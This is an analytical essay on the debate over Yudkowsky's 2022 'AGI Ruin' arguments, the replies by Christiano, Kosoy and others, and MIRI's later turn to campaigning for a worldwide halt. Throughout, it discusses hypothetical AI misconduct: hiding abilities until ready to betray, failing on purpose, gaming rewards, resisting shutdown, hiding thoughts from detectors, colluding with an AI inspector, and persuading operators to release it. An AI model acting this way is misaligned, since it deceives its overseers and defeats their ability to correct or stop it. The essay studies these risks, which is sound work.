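Christiano expected AI to become useful for alignment research well before it could destroy the world. It would suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes, at first only in small ways. He argued that by the time AI could double the speed of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research, so Yudkowsky could not assume that a self-improving AI would become lethal before any help arrived. He admitted that this help would not in itself solve the problem, since AIs might fail where humans had.

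He also doubted that a dangerous AI would hide its abilities until it was ready to attack. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and this training weeds out systems that hold back. Before anyone had an AI that could design molecular machines, they would have one that could do something slightly less impressive.

Kosoy gave two reasons to doubt that alignment research would keep up. AI research may have goals much easier to specify and measure, so training data for it would be easier to produce. An AI trained in a field with plenty of data could also fail on purpose in a field with little, where training had less chance to catch the failure.

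Kosoy also argued that self-improvement could speed up very suddenly, even if progress had been smooth before. Christiano had earlier modeled AI progress with a curve on which growth is proportional to the square of the current level:

dx/dt = kx²

Here x is the level of AI capability and k sets how fast AI improves itself. The curve rises smoothly but becomes infinite after a time of 1/(kx). Kosoy suggested that an AI designed specifically for self-improvement might follow a second curve, which starts lower and later overtakes the first. Suppose the second curve has a k five times as large and overtakes the first when the first is 7.5 years from becoming infinite. At the crossing, growth becomes five times as fast and the remaining time falls to 1.5 years, though capability itself does not jump.

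This shows that smooth progress so far does not rule out a sharp change later, but it does not show that such a second curve exists. Kosoy relied on theoretical models to argue that it does. Kosoy also expected advanced AI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that the alignment field could not recognize real progress even when humans made it. AI-written alignment research is useful only if people can tell good proposals from bad ones. If he was right, faster research might mostly produce more proposals that nobody could safely trust.

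### From safe training to dangerous use

Developers usually correct an AI by seeing what it does and adjusting it. Yudkowsky pointed out that they cannot do this with actions that kill them, so they have to train the AI while it is harmless and hope that the training still works once it is dangerous. Machine learning researchers call such a change between training and use a distribution shift. Cost forces a similar shift, because nobody can afford a million failed attempts at building molecular machines. Developers would not get 1,000 tries at burning all the GPUs either, because people would notice.

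Some problems may not appear until the AI is dangerous. An AI has a real opportunity to overthrow its makers only when it is strong enough to succeed. Researchers can simulate that opportunity for a weaker system and train the system not to take it. Yudkowsky expected this training to produce local fixes that would fail once a far smarter AI was thinking in different ways.

He also tried to estimate how many problems would show up late. One of the alignment problems of superintelligence is that the AI may deliberately behave well to deceive its makers. With no other information, a reasonable guess is that this problem falls somewhere in the middle in order of first appearance, so about half of the problems would first appear after AIs had started deceiving their makers.

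Christiano replied that this hardly changes the odds, because researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, he argued, everyone dies regardless of the other problems, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the rest. This answers the counting argument well, but it assumes that researchers would know whether they had succeeded. A method that only taught AIs to deceive more skillfully might look like a solution.

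Christiano also denied that training would involve a single drastic leap, since developers could keep training the AI as it gradually became more intelligent. A commenter answered that the important change is from cooperation to betrayal, which could still be sudden. If an AI would betray people only when it was confident of winning, developers would have no earlier betrayals to correct.

Continuous training should therefore help a great deal with an AI that makes honest mistakes, but much less with one that hides its goals until it can act on them. So it matters a lot whether training tends to produce the second kind.

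### What evolution suggests about an AI's goals

Yudkowsky thought it did, and his main evidence was the comparison with human evolution that Soares had used in 2018. Natural selection "trained" humans only to spread their genes, but that never became their goal, as contraception shows.

He also found the timing ominous. By his rough figures, humans took 50,000 years to reach general intelligence, and starting to farm 40,000 years in did not break the link between what they wanted and what spread their genes. That link broke late, when technology and culture changed very fast by evolution's standards and many of the conditions that had maintained it failed at once. He expected something similar if an AI's abilities grew quickly.

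From this he concluded that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far", which he called the central result. An AI with a false belief makes bad predictions, so training can correct the belief. The same general methods of finding out what is true also work almost everywhere, which is why humans could reach the Moon although their ancestors never needed rockets. Training has no such way to correct a wrong goal that produces good behavior. Human ancestors who wanted sex and rich food left descendants whether or not they cared about spreading their genes. When circumstances changed, their descendants kept their general intelligence, but their desires became much less effective at spreading their genes.

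Yudkowsky thought an AI that pursued its training target exactly would be deadly too. The target is usually a reward signal, and a clever enough AI can get a high reward by deceiving its operators or taking control of whatever produces the signal. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, by a LessWrong reader, gives the simpler example of a cleaning robot that closes its eye when told to make sure it sees no mess. People also make predictable errors when they judge an AI's work, so an AI that learns from human feedback to predict their judgments will learn the errors as well.

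Christiano agreed with much of this. He didn't think anyone could write a reward that an arbitrarily smart AI could safely maximize, and he hoped instead to make the reward smarter as the AI improved. He also agreed that training an AI to get reward does not generally make it want reward, and that AIs with very different motives might all behave well in training.

But he thought evolution was a weak comparison, because people can deliberately shape an AI's training. He considered animal breeding a closer one. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thought people would quite likely have those traits across the whole current range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued the breeding, he thought it might not fail until far beyond that range.

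Kosoy replied that breeders can select from friendly humans who already exist, whereas there is no aligned superhuman AI to select. The people being bred might also learn to game the tests. Yudkowsky could also have replied with his earlier argument that evolution is the only known case of an optimizing process producing general intelligence, since breeders started with animals that evolution had already made. That is a good reason to take evolution seriously, but a single case is weak support for near-certainty about a different process.

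One commenter on Christiano's reply thought humans were grounds for hope, because genes and fairly crude rewards reliably produce people who care about things in the world, such as their families, rather than only about pleasant sensations. These attachments survive big changes in how people understand the world. Physicists, for example, still love their children after learning what matter is made of. This partly answers Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how to point a mind at things beyond its own inputs, since it shows that some process does so. But another commenter noted that nobody chose what humans would care about, whereas an AI developer has to choose what the AI will care about and then make it care about that.

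Yudkowsky considered two kinds of goal a developer might give an AI. The first is what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI with that goal could safely run the world unsupervised, but he thought the goal was far too complicated to teach on a first try. The second is corrigibility, which means letting people correct the AI or shut it down even though it does not fully share their values. This is simpler, but it conflicts with almost every other goal, because an AI that has been shut down can't pursue its goals. He compared training an AI to be corrigible to teaching a system general arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might make the exception hold for familiar problems, but he expected it to break on new ones.

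MIRI had tried and failed to write a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. Christiano thought this was little evidence that the problem was hard. He said MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve, and that humanity as a whole had put very little work into alignment. Kosoy broadly agreed, but was also pessimistic about a formula for corrigibility. The conflict between accepting shutdown and pursuing a goal is a better argument than MIRI's failure, because it explains why the problem might be hard for anyone. Because of this conflict, training has to overcome a strong pressure, though it might still succeed.

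### Whether people can check a smarter AI

All of this would be much less dangerous if people could reliably check an AI before using it. Yudkowsky doubted that they could do so by reading its thoughts. In 2022, he said, nobody could look inside a large neural network and tell whether it was planning to kill everyone. Better tools might detect such a plan, but as he had written in the April post, that would not show anyone how to build an AI without one. Training the AI to satisfy the detector would partly teach it to hide its bad thoughts.

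He didn't think they could check its plans either. He argued that an AI would have to be much weaker than humans in a field for people to understand every effect of its plans there in advance. Someone in the thirteenth century, he wrote, could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design depends on laws of physics they don't know. He thought people understood their own minds about as poorly, so an AI in a sealed computer might persuade its operators to release it by methods they wouldn't recognize even if they saw them.

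Christiano thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and knew little about the current state of the field. He also thought that in almost every kind of research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A physicist, for example, may need years to find an explanation that colleagues can test in a month. Kosoy agreed that checking is easier, and said Yudkowsky had failed to acknowledge this.

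But those colleagues usually know what kinds of mistake to look for, and the physicist is not trying to fool them. An AI with hostile aims could search for a proposal whose flaw they would miss. One way to limit this is to break a task into small steps, so that each human checker sees little information and the AI has fewer chances to mislead them. Kosoy doubted that this would work outside formal mathematics. Each step of a formal proof follows fixed rules, but judging an ordinary argument often means learning a new way of thinking, which a person can't do from one small piece.

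Yudkowsky also argued that using one AI to check another could fail because the two might make a deal. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs molecular machines, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips inspects the design. The designer could promise the inspector half the universe for approving the design, and sufficiently advanced AIs might be able to verify such a promise by examining each other's code. For similar reasons, he expected 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

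Christiano answered that early AIs would be too messy to reason about each other's code in this way. He added that developers didn't need to rely on the inspector's motives, because they could train it to compete and keep whichever version raised the most convincing objections. Kosoy warned that an inspector might compete honestly most of the time and then stay quiet at a critical moment, when it would be too late for retraining to help.

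### Whether the list argues for its conclusions

Christiano's overall complaint was that Yudkowsky "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He conceded that many of Yudkowsky's considerations were good. But he said Yudkowsky often treated things that might matter eventually, such as AIs reading each other's code, as important for the first dangerous systems without explaining why. He also said Yudkowsky tended to become pessimistic about a whole line of research when one technique failed, although future researchers could look for a version that worked.

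Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky was relying on intuitions built up over years. He compared the dispute to one between two mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem, who would need a proof to settle it, however experienced they were. Yudkowsky had said he found his central ideas hard to explain. A commenter who had debated him thought they would have been easier to explain if he understood them well enough to be so confident.

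Yudkowsky's side had some answers to the criticism. He had written the June list for people who already knew the basics, and he had not promised a careful proof. He did give reasons in the evolution argument and in the objection to training against a detector. Christiano also acknowledged, when introducing his own disagreements, that he mostly stated them without argument. Kosoy found the charge of overconfidence largely fair but thought many optimists were overconfident too, and repeated the rocket comparison from Yudkowsky's April post.

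That comparison supports serious worry, but it can't justify a particular number. Surprises usually hurt when a project needs many things to go right. The two men disagreed about how many things have to go right with AI and how often engineers get to correct mistakes.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises doesn't give the chance of extinction, because the premises are not independent and humanity could still die if one were false. If they were independent and each were 90% likely, the chance that all six were true would be about 53%. To reach 99%, each would have to be about 99.8% likely. Yudkowsky also saw many of the difficulties as separate ways to fail. If an AI project faced ten independent problems, each with a 30% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 3% chance of surviving. Christiano replied that reasons for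 hope can add up in the same way, since several approaches might each be enough.

The argument depends on the first failure being fatal. If the first hostile AIs could do only limited damage, people could learn from them as they do with other technologies, which Yudkowsky had said would eventually work. Christiano gave some reason to expect weaker AIs to cause trouble earlier, but he agreed that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control once extremely powerful unaligned AIs were running.

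The deadline and the need for a pivotal act explain why somebody would run a dangerous AI before anyone knew how to align it. If governments could stop AI development everywhere, humanity would still have only one critical try, but it could spend much longer preparing. In the comment on Kosoy's review, Yudkowsky said humanity should "back off" and make people more intelligent before continuing. A good enough defense built from weaker AIs would also give humanity more time, though neither a halt nor such a defense would show that alignment is easy.

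Inspection matters mainly because it could give people more tries. With a trustworthy test, they could reject a murderous AI before running it at full power, so a mistake would set them back months instead of killing them. They would still need to build an AI that passed without being trained on the test, and do it before a competitor ran something worse.

The rest of the argument depends on whether the good behavior an AI learns in safe conditions survives in dangerous ones. If it usually does, the first critical try will probably succeed, and the deadline matters much less. If it usually doesn't, the other premises make failure hard to avoid. Yudkowsky supports the second possibility with one example from evolution and an abstract argument about why abilities carry over to new conditions more easily than goals. These are good reasons to take the danger seriously, but not to be nearly certain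 of it. Experiments on weaker AIs can test this part of the argument more directly than the others.

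## Whom the 2022 posts blamed

TIME's short profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) reported that Yudkowsky "admitted defeat" in the April post. That is true, but it doesn't specify what he admitted. Someone whose project has failed may admit only that the work did not succeed. They may also admit that they should have tried a different plan, or that somebody was at fault because they had good reason to do better and didn't. For example, a search party can fail to find a lost climber because of bad weather, because it chose the wrong valley, or because its leader overslept.

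Yudkowsky freely said that MIRI's work had not succeeded, but he almost never said its research plan was wrong. He mostly found fault with other people.

### What Yudkowsky admitted about MIRI

Yudkowsky wrote in the April post that MIRI "didn't solve AGI alignment" and in the June list that it never found a formula for an agent that allows shutdown. Those are failures to get results, but point 41 of the June list describes a more personal one. He wrote that he had known he lacked the stamina to be a star researcher and had "tried really really hard to replace myself" before his health got worse, but he was still the one writing the list 21 years after he started.

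He admitted that he had failed to train a successor, but he didn't say how he had tried, what went wrong, or that he had gone about it badly. He wanted to pass on the ability to notice fatal difficulties without needing someone else to argue you into seeing them. In point 39 he called this ability opaque to him and said he did not know how to teach it.

Yudkowsky came closer to regret in the April post, though not about alignment research. The imaginary reader remarks that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around while the world is ending. Yudkowsky answers that he failed to teach them what he knows, and that with hindsight he would have warned them not to try. He seems to mean that they should not have tried to reason about consequences the way he does. He had also given up trying to avoid panic.

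Yudkowsky defended the research. In April 2022 he said that somebody needed to make a serious attempt, and he said much the same in February 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. In *Full Transcript*, the text of that interview, he says that most of MIRI's lines of research had not succeeded and that this was "a respectable thing to do". He adds that if you already know your research will work, you are probably not doing research.

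This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MIRI should not have tried. But the same answer would apply to any honest project with an uncertain result, so it can't show that MIRI chose a better project than the alternatives. For example, MIRI could have spent the same years on experiments with neural networks, and if those had failed, Yudkowsky could have defended them in the same words.

Around the time of the June list, Bensinger described the leadership's view more carefully in a comment that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had reviewed. He wrote that both men felt their past research had failed. But as he understood it, they thought MIRI's research was producing results, though too slowly to matter before AGI arrived. If that is right, their main mistake may have been about how much time they had.

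It is hard for anyone outside MIRI to check why its work failed. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that nobody really knows what MIRI tried in some areas or why it failed. Yudkowsky linked to a few papers on corrigibility that he considered failures, but the post's author knew of no detailed post-mortem from him or MIRI. Other researchers therefore can't learn much from MIRI's mistakes or tell a sensible plan that failed from a poor one.

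### What he said about everyone else

Yudkowsky was much harsher about the rest of the alignment field, which is the subject of points 37 to 43.

Yudkowsky blamed researchers for feeling free to stay cheerful until something went wrong. He described a familiar pattern in which young scientists take on a hard problem, ignore the older ones who warn them, fail, and eventually become cynical veterans themselves. His example was the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on AI, whose organizers thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement in one summer. They were far too optimistic, but they survived and other people could try again. He argued that if the first big failure kills everyone, there will be no veterans. He concluded that researchers should adopt a veteran's pessimism immediately, since anyone who can predict how they will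 later change their mind should change it now.

Point 38 is about why researchers choose certain problems. Yudkowsky thought the real problems were out of reach, so a researcher who took them on would probably fail and have nothing to publish. Most people who stay in the field are therefore working on problems where they can appear to succeed. This can happen without anyone lying, because people with solvable problems get papers and funding, while those with unsolvable ones leave or never join.

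He also said the field had no "recognition function", meaning no way to recognize real progress. A billion dollars would therefore produce mostly noise, which would drown out any useful work elsewhere.

The argument about incentives is fairly convincing, and similar pressures exist in many sciences. But it applies to MIRI too. MIRI graded its own work in 2015 and 2016 highest in pure theory, roughly as you would expect if researchers drift toward problems they can solve. In its favor, MIRI published its bad marks and later gave up on a project it had worked on for years. Even so, if this drift can happen at an organization that constantly worries about it, it is probably not a sign of bad character elsewhere.

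In point 40 Yudkowsky doubted that it would help to pay famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each to work on alignment, as some people hoped to do. Many had proved themselves in fields where researchers quickly find out whether they are right, and they might do much worse without that feedback. He wrote that they could not tell good alignment work from bad, and that neither could the funders "without me standing over their shoulders", which he didn't have the stamina to do. He had a little more hope for large prizes for good work already done, with separate grants for people who seemed likely to do it.

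He raised similar ideas on Bankless, where he imagined putting researchers on a large island and finding some way to send him their ideas to approve or reject. He also said that MIRI was holding a large cryptocurrency donation until it found a use that would help, so MIRI was at least following his advice not to spend money for show.

This makes Yudkowsky the judge of alignment work, but if nobody else can tell good work from bad, nobody else can check his judgment. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, raised a version of this problem in an exchange reposted under MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. Yudkowsky had said that present-day civilization would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its academic institutions could not tell real work from bogus work. Wei Dai replied that if this was true, policymakers could not tell that Yudkowsky was right either.

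In point 41, Yudkowsky wrote that a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written the June list unprompted, and that apparently nobody else had. He admitted that some of his analysis was certainly wrong. He also said that other people might have the knowledge but lack the ability to write it up, though he wasn't hopeful that this was true.

The last two points are about planning. Yudkowsky thought that civilizations that survive have had a written plan for decades, and that it is not secret. On Earth, most organizations had no plan, and a few might produce one mainly to look good. The people in charge should have been looking for holes in their own plans, but they were leaving that to "one tired guy with health problems". In a surviving world, half the people entering string theory would have gone into alignment instead.

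MIRI doesn't meet this standard either. It was still looking for a plan in 2022, and it had kept much of its earlier research secret. Yudkowsky could answer that MIRI at least admitted it had no plan instead of pretending to have one. But in point 42 he treated the missing plans as other people's responsibility, and even said most organizations lacked one because he hadn't taken the time to yell at them.

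He then softened the accusation slightly, writing that a lot of the better-run worlds would die too, because such a problem is hard to solve on the first try. He was accusing people of wasting part of humanity's chance, which might not have been very good anyway.

Most of the relevant passages fit into the three kinds of admission fairly easily:

| Passage | Whom it concerns | What it amounts to |
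|---|---|---|
| MIRI did not solve alignment (April) | MIRI | The work did not succeed |
| No formula for an agent that allows shutdown (June, point 23) | MIRI | The work did not succeed |
| He tried to replace himself and could not (June, point 41) | Yudkowsky | The work did not succeed |
| He would have warned some fans not to try (April) | Yudkowsky | A wrong choice, but not about research |
| Researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed (June, point 38) | The alignment field | Fault, mostly because of incentives |
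| Funders cannot judge alignment work (June, point 40) | Funders | A wrong plan for spending money |
| There is no written plan (June, point 42) | Most organizations | Fault |
| Some AI leaders openly disdain safety (June, point 4) | Facebook's AI lab | Fault |

### How researchers replied

Some researchers had already objected when Yudkowsky criticized the field in the September 2021 chat, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi replied angrily in the comments. Shimi thought MIRI had a record of choosing research with a very indirect effect on alignment, which made its dismissal of everyone else hard to accept. Shimi also had to keep telling stressed newcomers that they did not need to master decision theory to do useful work.

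Shimi mainly complained that when MIRI's researchers found they were not making progress, they declared that everyone else was failing too. They could have tried "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning AI built with existing methods such as neural networks. Nearly every researcher Shimi knew outside MIRI's core thought this was possible, though perhaps very hard, and Shimi had seen no good argument that it was impossible.

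Shimi later apologized for being needlessly aggressive and uncharitable, but still cared about the underlying issues. Another commenter was sorry to see the apology. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky often lowered the status of people who disagreed with him, for instance by calling their contributions fake or stressing how far behind they were, and that anger was a reasonable response.

Other people thought Shimi had misread Yudkowsky, who had said that humans would almost certainly fail at prosaic alignment, not that it was impossible. Yudkowsky had also praised a few researchers, including Christiano. Someone at MIRI pointed out that the institute was funding Stuart Armstrong's research and employed Evan Hubinger, who both worked on different approaches from its leaders.

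One commenter compared Yudkowsky to someone who wants to solve ageing and keeps meeting people who offer cancer treatments, which might be good but wouldn't stop patients from growing old. Shimi answered that people who study ageing use fairly ordinary techniques too. Another commenter imagined engineers trying to build a bridge to the moon by developing stronger metals, which would be a real advance but wouldn't solve the problem that the moon moves.

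These comparisons explain how Yudkowsky could respect someone's work and still think it would not help. They don't show that Yudkowsky was right, because they rest on the premise that existing methods can't reach the central problem, which Shimi disputed. A third commenter suggested that MIRI's senior researchers spend an hour a month attacking problems such as corrigibility and publish the transcripts, including the failures. Other people could then have judged how hard the researchers were trying and seen why they gave up on particular ideas.

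Christiano, responding to the June version of the criticism, rejected the test in point 41. He thought the list mostly collected points people had made before, and that other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize writing a similar one. In his view, they were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties elsewhere. He also doubted that civilizations survive by having the kind of plan Yudkowsky wanted, and saw no reason to defer to Yudkowsky about what successful plans look like.

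I think Christiano is right about the test. Whether someone has written a long list of dangers is some evidence of their interests and how they spend their time, but weak evidence of whether they can solve one of the problems on it. Yudkowsky's point about incentives is better, and it could be true even if much of the field was doing useful work. His stronger claim, that the field was making no real progress, depends on whether he is right about which problems matter, and later results bear on that.

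### How Soares explained his pessimism

Soares also thought humanity was failing, but he was worried by how people were approaching alignment rather than by its technical difficulty. He explained this in a 2022 post about the "sharp left turn", his name for the point at which an AI's abilities begin to work in many new areas while its alignment does not. In a passage quoted in the comments on MIRI's 2024 update, he called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because of the technical difficulty. He thought alignment was "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", though perhaps somewhat trickier than usual, but hardly anyone seemed to be working on the hard parts.

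Yudkowsky partly agreed, since he had written that people could solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries. But he attributed most of the danger to having only one critical try, which is nobody's fault. Soares put more weight on what people chose to work on.

That view is more hopeful, because people can change what they work on, but it also makes the failure look worse. If alignment is impossibly hard, a bad research plan may have made very little difference, but if it is an ordinary scientific problem, better choices might have solved it. Those choices include MIRI's own. In its 2024 update, MIRI did include itself when it said there had been little progress, and it described the rest of the field as mostly working on other topics or assuming the central difficulties away.

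Bensinger had made a similar criticism in mid-2022 without questioning anyone's motives. He thought nearly all full-time alignment researchers were relying on hopeful assumptions, for example that an AI's good behavior would carry over to new conditions as well as its abilities did. If those assumptions were false, the research would be useless. He wanted more projects that would probably fail but would help a lot in the world he expected. His criticism was that the field had chosen the wrong plan, which researchers could discuss without first having to defend their honesty.

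### The silence about pivotal acts

Bensinger also criticized the wider community in comments on the June list. Many effective altruists and LessWrong readers believed that if lots of groups built AGI, at least one would destroy the world. He thought it obviously followed that one of the first groups would need to carry out a pivotal act, yet for years people had mostly avoided thinking about this. He suspected that some treated alignment as an enjoyable puzzle and ignored anything outside its rules, while others wanted to look serious and respectable.

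One reader said they had kept quiet because they worried about giving ideas to bad people and assumed that others better at mathematics or philosophy were already considering the matter in private. They admitted that the second reason was plausibly "a dereliction of duty". Bensinger replied that this sort of caution had "turned out to do more harm than good", and that the community "very probably should have done things differently from the get-go". He recommended thinking about a risky subject alone, then discussing it with friends, and then publishing if there still seemed to be no strong reason for silence.

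This was a much clearer admission of strategic failure than anything in the two posts, but it was about how the community talked, not about MIRI's research. Even in the June list, Yudkowsky would not name the pivotal acts he had in mind.

Another commenter thought Bensinger was being unfair, because many researchers, like Christiano, expected gradual progress and saw no need for a single decisive act. Ignoring a situation you consider unlikely is less serious than having no plan for the one you expect. That is a fair defense of researchers who had thought about it. But the commenter also said surveyed researchers had given at least a 10% chance to scenarios in which a pivotal act would be possible, which seems too high to leave unexamined.

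### What the posts left out about OpenAI

In both posts, Yudkowsky wrote a good deal about companies that might destroy the world. He named DeepMind, Anthropic and Facebook's AI lab, but not OpenAI, although he mentioned its model GPT-3 in the June list. He did not discuss how the companies came to exist, or say that people worried about AGI had helped to start, staff and fund AI companies.

Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Some months before OpenAI's launch in 2015, Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss founding an AI research organization. According to an account quoted on LessWrong, the guests included Elon Musk, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic. Christiano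 worked on alignment at OpenAI for years, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

By 2021 some people in effective altruism were discussing whether this had been a mistake. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, mentioned the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of the movement's concern about AI had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse this view, but said he had not seen the community spend much time on the question.

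In a 2021 tweet, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its founders did in their lives could matter by comparison. Readers discussed the tweet on LessWrong under the title *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One assumed he was at least half joking, but others, including the person who started the discussion, thought he meant it.

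He told the story at more length on Bankless in February 2023. When Musk attended a conference on AI risk, apparently the 2015 one in Puerto Rico, Yudkowsky hoped that powerful people were finally taking notice. The result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought its founders were worried that a secret elite would control AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to make it safe. He expected even a safe AGI to depend on strict limits that anyone with a copy could remove, so sharing the technology openly would make things worse. He believed Musk had chosen openness because friends were calling him a Luddite. Yudkowsky said he did his "crying late at night" then, before going back to work until he ran out of things to try.

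He has since called OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack", in an undated remark quoted in Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*. But he added that this made no difference and that the law should treat all the companies alike.

Not everyone accepted that OpenAI had done so much damage. In the 2021 discussion, one commenter doubted that AI developers would have cooperated much without it. Another thought OpenAI had made things worse by adding a second leading laboratory, encouraging people to expect open publication, and showing competitors how much they could gain by making language models larger. This commenter agreed that most of that would probably have happened eventually, and said it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. An OpenAI employee of more than five years welcomed the conversation and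 said the issue had caused them discomfort and anxiety countless times.

Yudkowsky had attacked OpenAI in public less than a year earlier, so his opinion of it was no secret in 2022. But someone who read only the June list would think that the people around him had failed by doing too little or by working on the wrong problems. If he was right about OpenAI, some of them had also helped bring the danger closer. One reader of the tweet argued that, by Yudkowsky's own reasoning, this harm could outweigh all the good done by spreading concern about AI.

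That conclusion doesn't make Yudkowsky responsible for what OpenAI's founders did. He had warned them that AGI was dangerous, and they responded by building an organization he thought was a terrible idea. It is harder to say that the people who gave OpenAI money or went to work there weren't responsible. They may have hoped to make it safer, and may have partly succeeded, but they chose to help it. Yudkowsky did not discuss that choice in either post.

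## Whether MIRI's change of strategy conceded that its earlier plan was wrong

Neither of the 2022 posts proposed a campaign to stop AI development. Nine months after the June list, Yudkowsky was calling for one, and by 2024 it was MIRI's main purpose. MIRI attributed the change mostly to new events, which would make its earlier plan look reasonable for its time. But Yudkowsky also suspected that he had misjudged the public, and one of his longest-standing critics argued that the plan had been bad from the beginning.

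### From alignment research to a worldwide halt

In TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI models. An open letter at the time was asking for a six-month pause. His proposal required an international agreement strong enough to make countries comply.

In January 2024 MIRI said it had reorganized around this aim. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wanted the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious users. MIRI would also explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly to make an agreement more likely. Its research would continue, but probably as a lower priority. If governments weren't ready to stop, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the laws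 and technical controls needed to shut down a dangerous project later.

MIRI's communications strategy, which followed the same year, shortened the objective to "Shut it Down". The communications manager wrote that several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, and gave three reasons for refusing. Other groups were already making the cautious case, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. Audiences could tell when someone was trying to manipulate them, and politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they truly believed that AI would otherwise kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI left protests to other groups. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck.

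The strategy mentioned plans for a short book, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A month earlier, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) had set out MIRI's position in an article, *The Problem*. They expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, but wrote that governments could prevent it by responding aggressively enough. In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using existing AI.

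MIRI's new work cost about as much as its old work. It expected to spend roughly $7.1 million in 2025, similar to other recent years, and about $8 million in 2026. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI later reported raising $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, together a little over half the goal.

By 2026 MIRI looked much more like a campaign than a mathematics institute. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), introduced AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel, and listed television and university appearances alongside six new papers on AI governance. That autumn MIRI wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun", pointing to a series of rogue AI incidents and to calls for a possible slowdown from AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees. Soares, now MIRI's president, was still gloomy.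 In October Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thought humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left.

MIRI was still about as pessimistic about alignment research as it had been in April 2022, but it now had a request that a voter or senator could act on.

### Why MIRI said it changed course

Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution than in an agreement between governments. In the technical solution, an aligned AI would somehow stop the spread of dangerous ones. MIRI's hope in technical work then fell further, while its attempts to talk to the public went better than it expected.

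The technical part of the explanation was that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. They took this as a sign that developers might build a lethal AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI within ten years. The median was nine years, though one researcher expected it to take 52.

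Bourgon said more about the politics, reporting that Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's site for a week and that many people with no background in the subject reacted sensibly to it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, had begun to warn about AI in public. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon also attended a US Senate forum on AI, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

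Nobody at MIRI could have pointed to any of this in 2013, or to much of it in June 2022. It is a good reason to think that campaigning became more promising in 2023, but it doesn't fully explain why MIRI waited until then. MIRI's leaders had already lost hope in their main research project by December 2020. Bourgon defended the new strategy by saying that policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. By that standard, trying to persuade governments might already have been the best plan available in 2021, when MIRI's research prospects were nearly as poor as in 2023.

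Yudkowsky had argued against a campaign at the time because he saw no use for the short delay it might win. By 2024 he and Soares had a use for a delay. They thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. Humanity should first find ways to make people smarter, for example through uploading (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), and then leave alignment to the smarter people.

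Some people thought MIRI was wrong to give up on research. Lisa Thiergart, who had commented on drafts of the update, dissented in a footnote. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's greater strength in the longer term was research. She wanted more experiments and more work on safety standards, addressed to regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. She thought these people needed strong technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones.

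The LessWrong reader aysja went further and thought someone might still solve alignment within ten years. By aysja's count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to the central problem, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought filled space, because they assumed that something must be absolutely at rest. Progress seemed impossible until Einstein dropped the assumption. On this view, MIRI was wrong to treat its own failure, and that of a few like-minded people, as evidence about what anyone could do.

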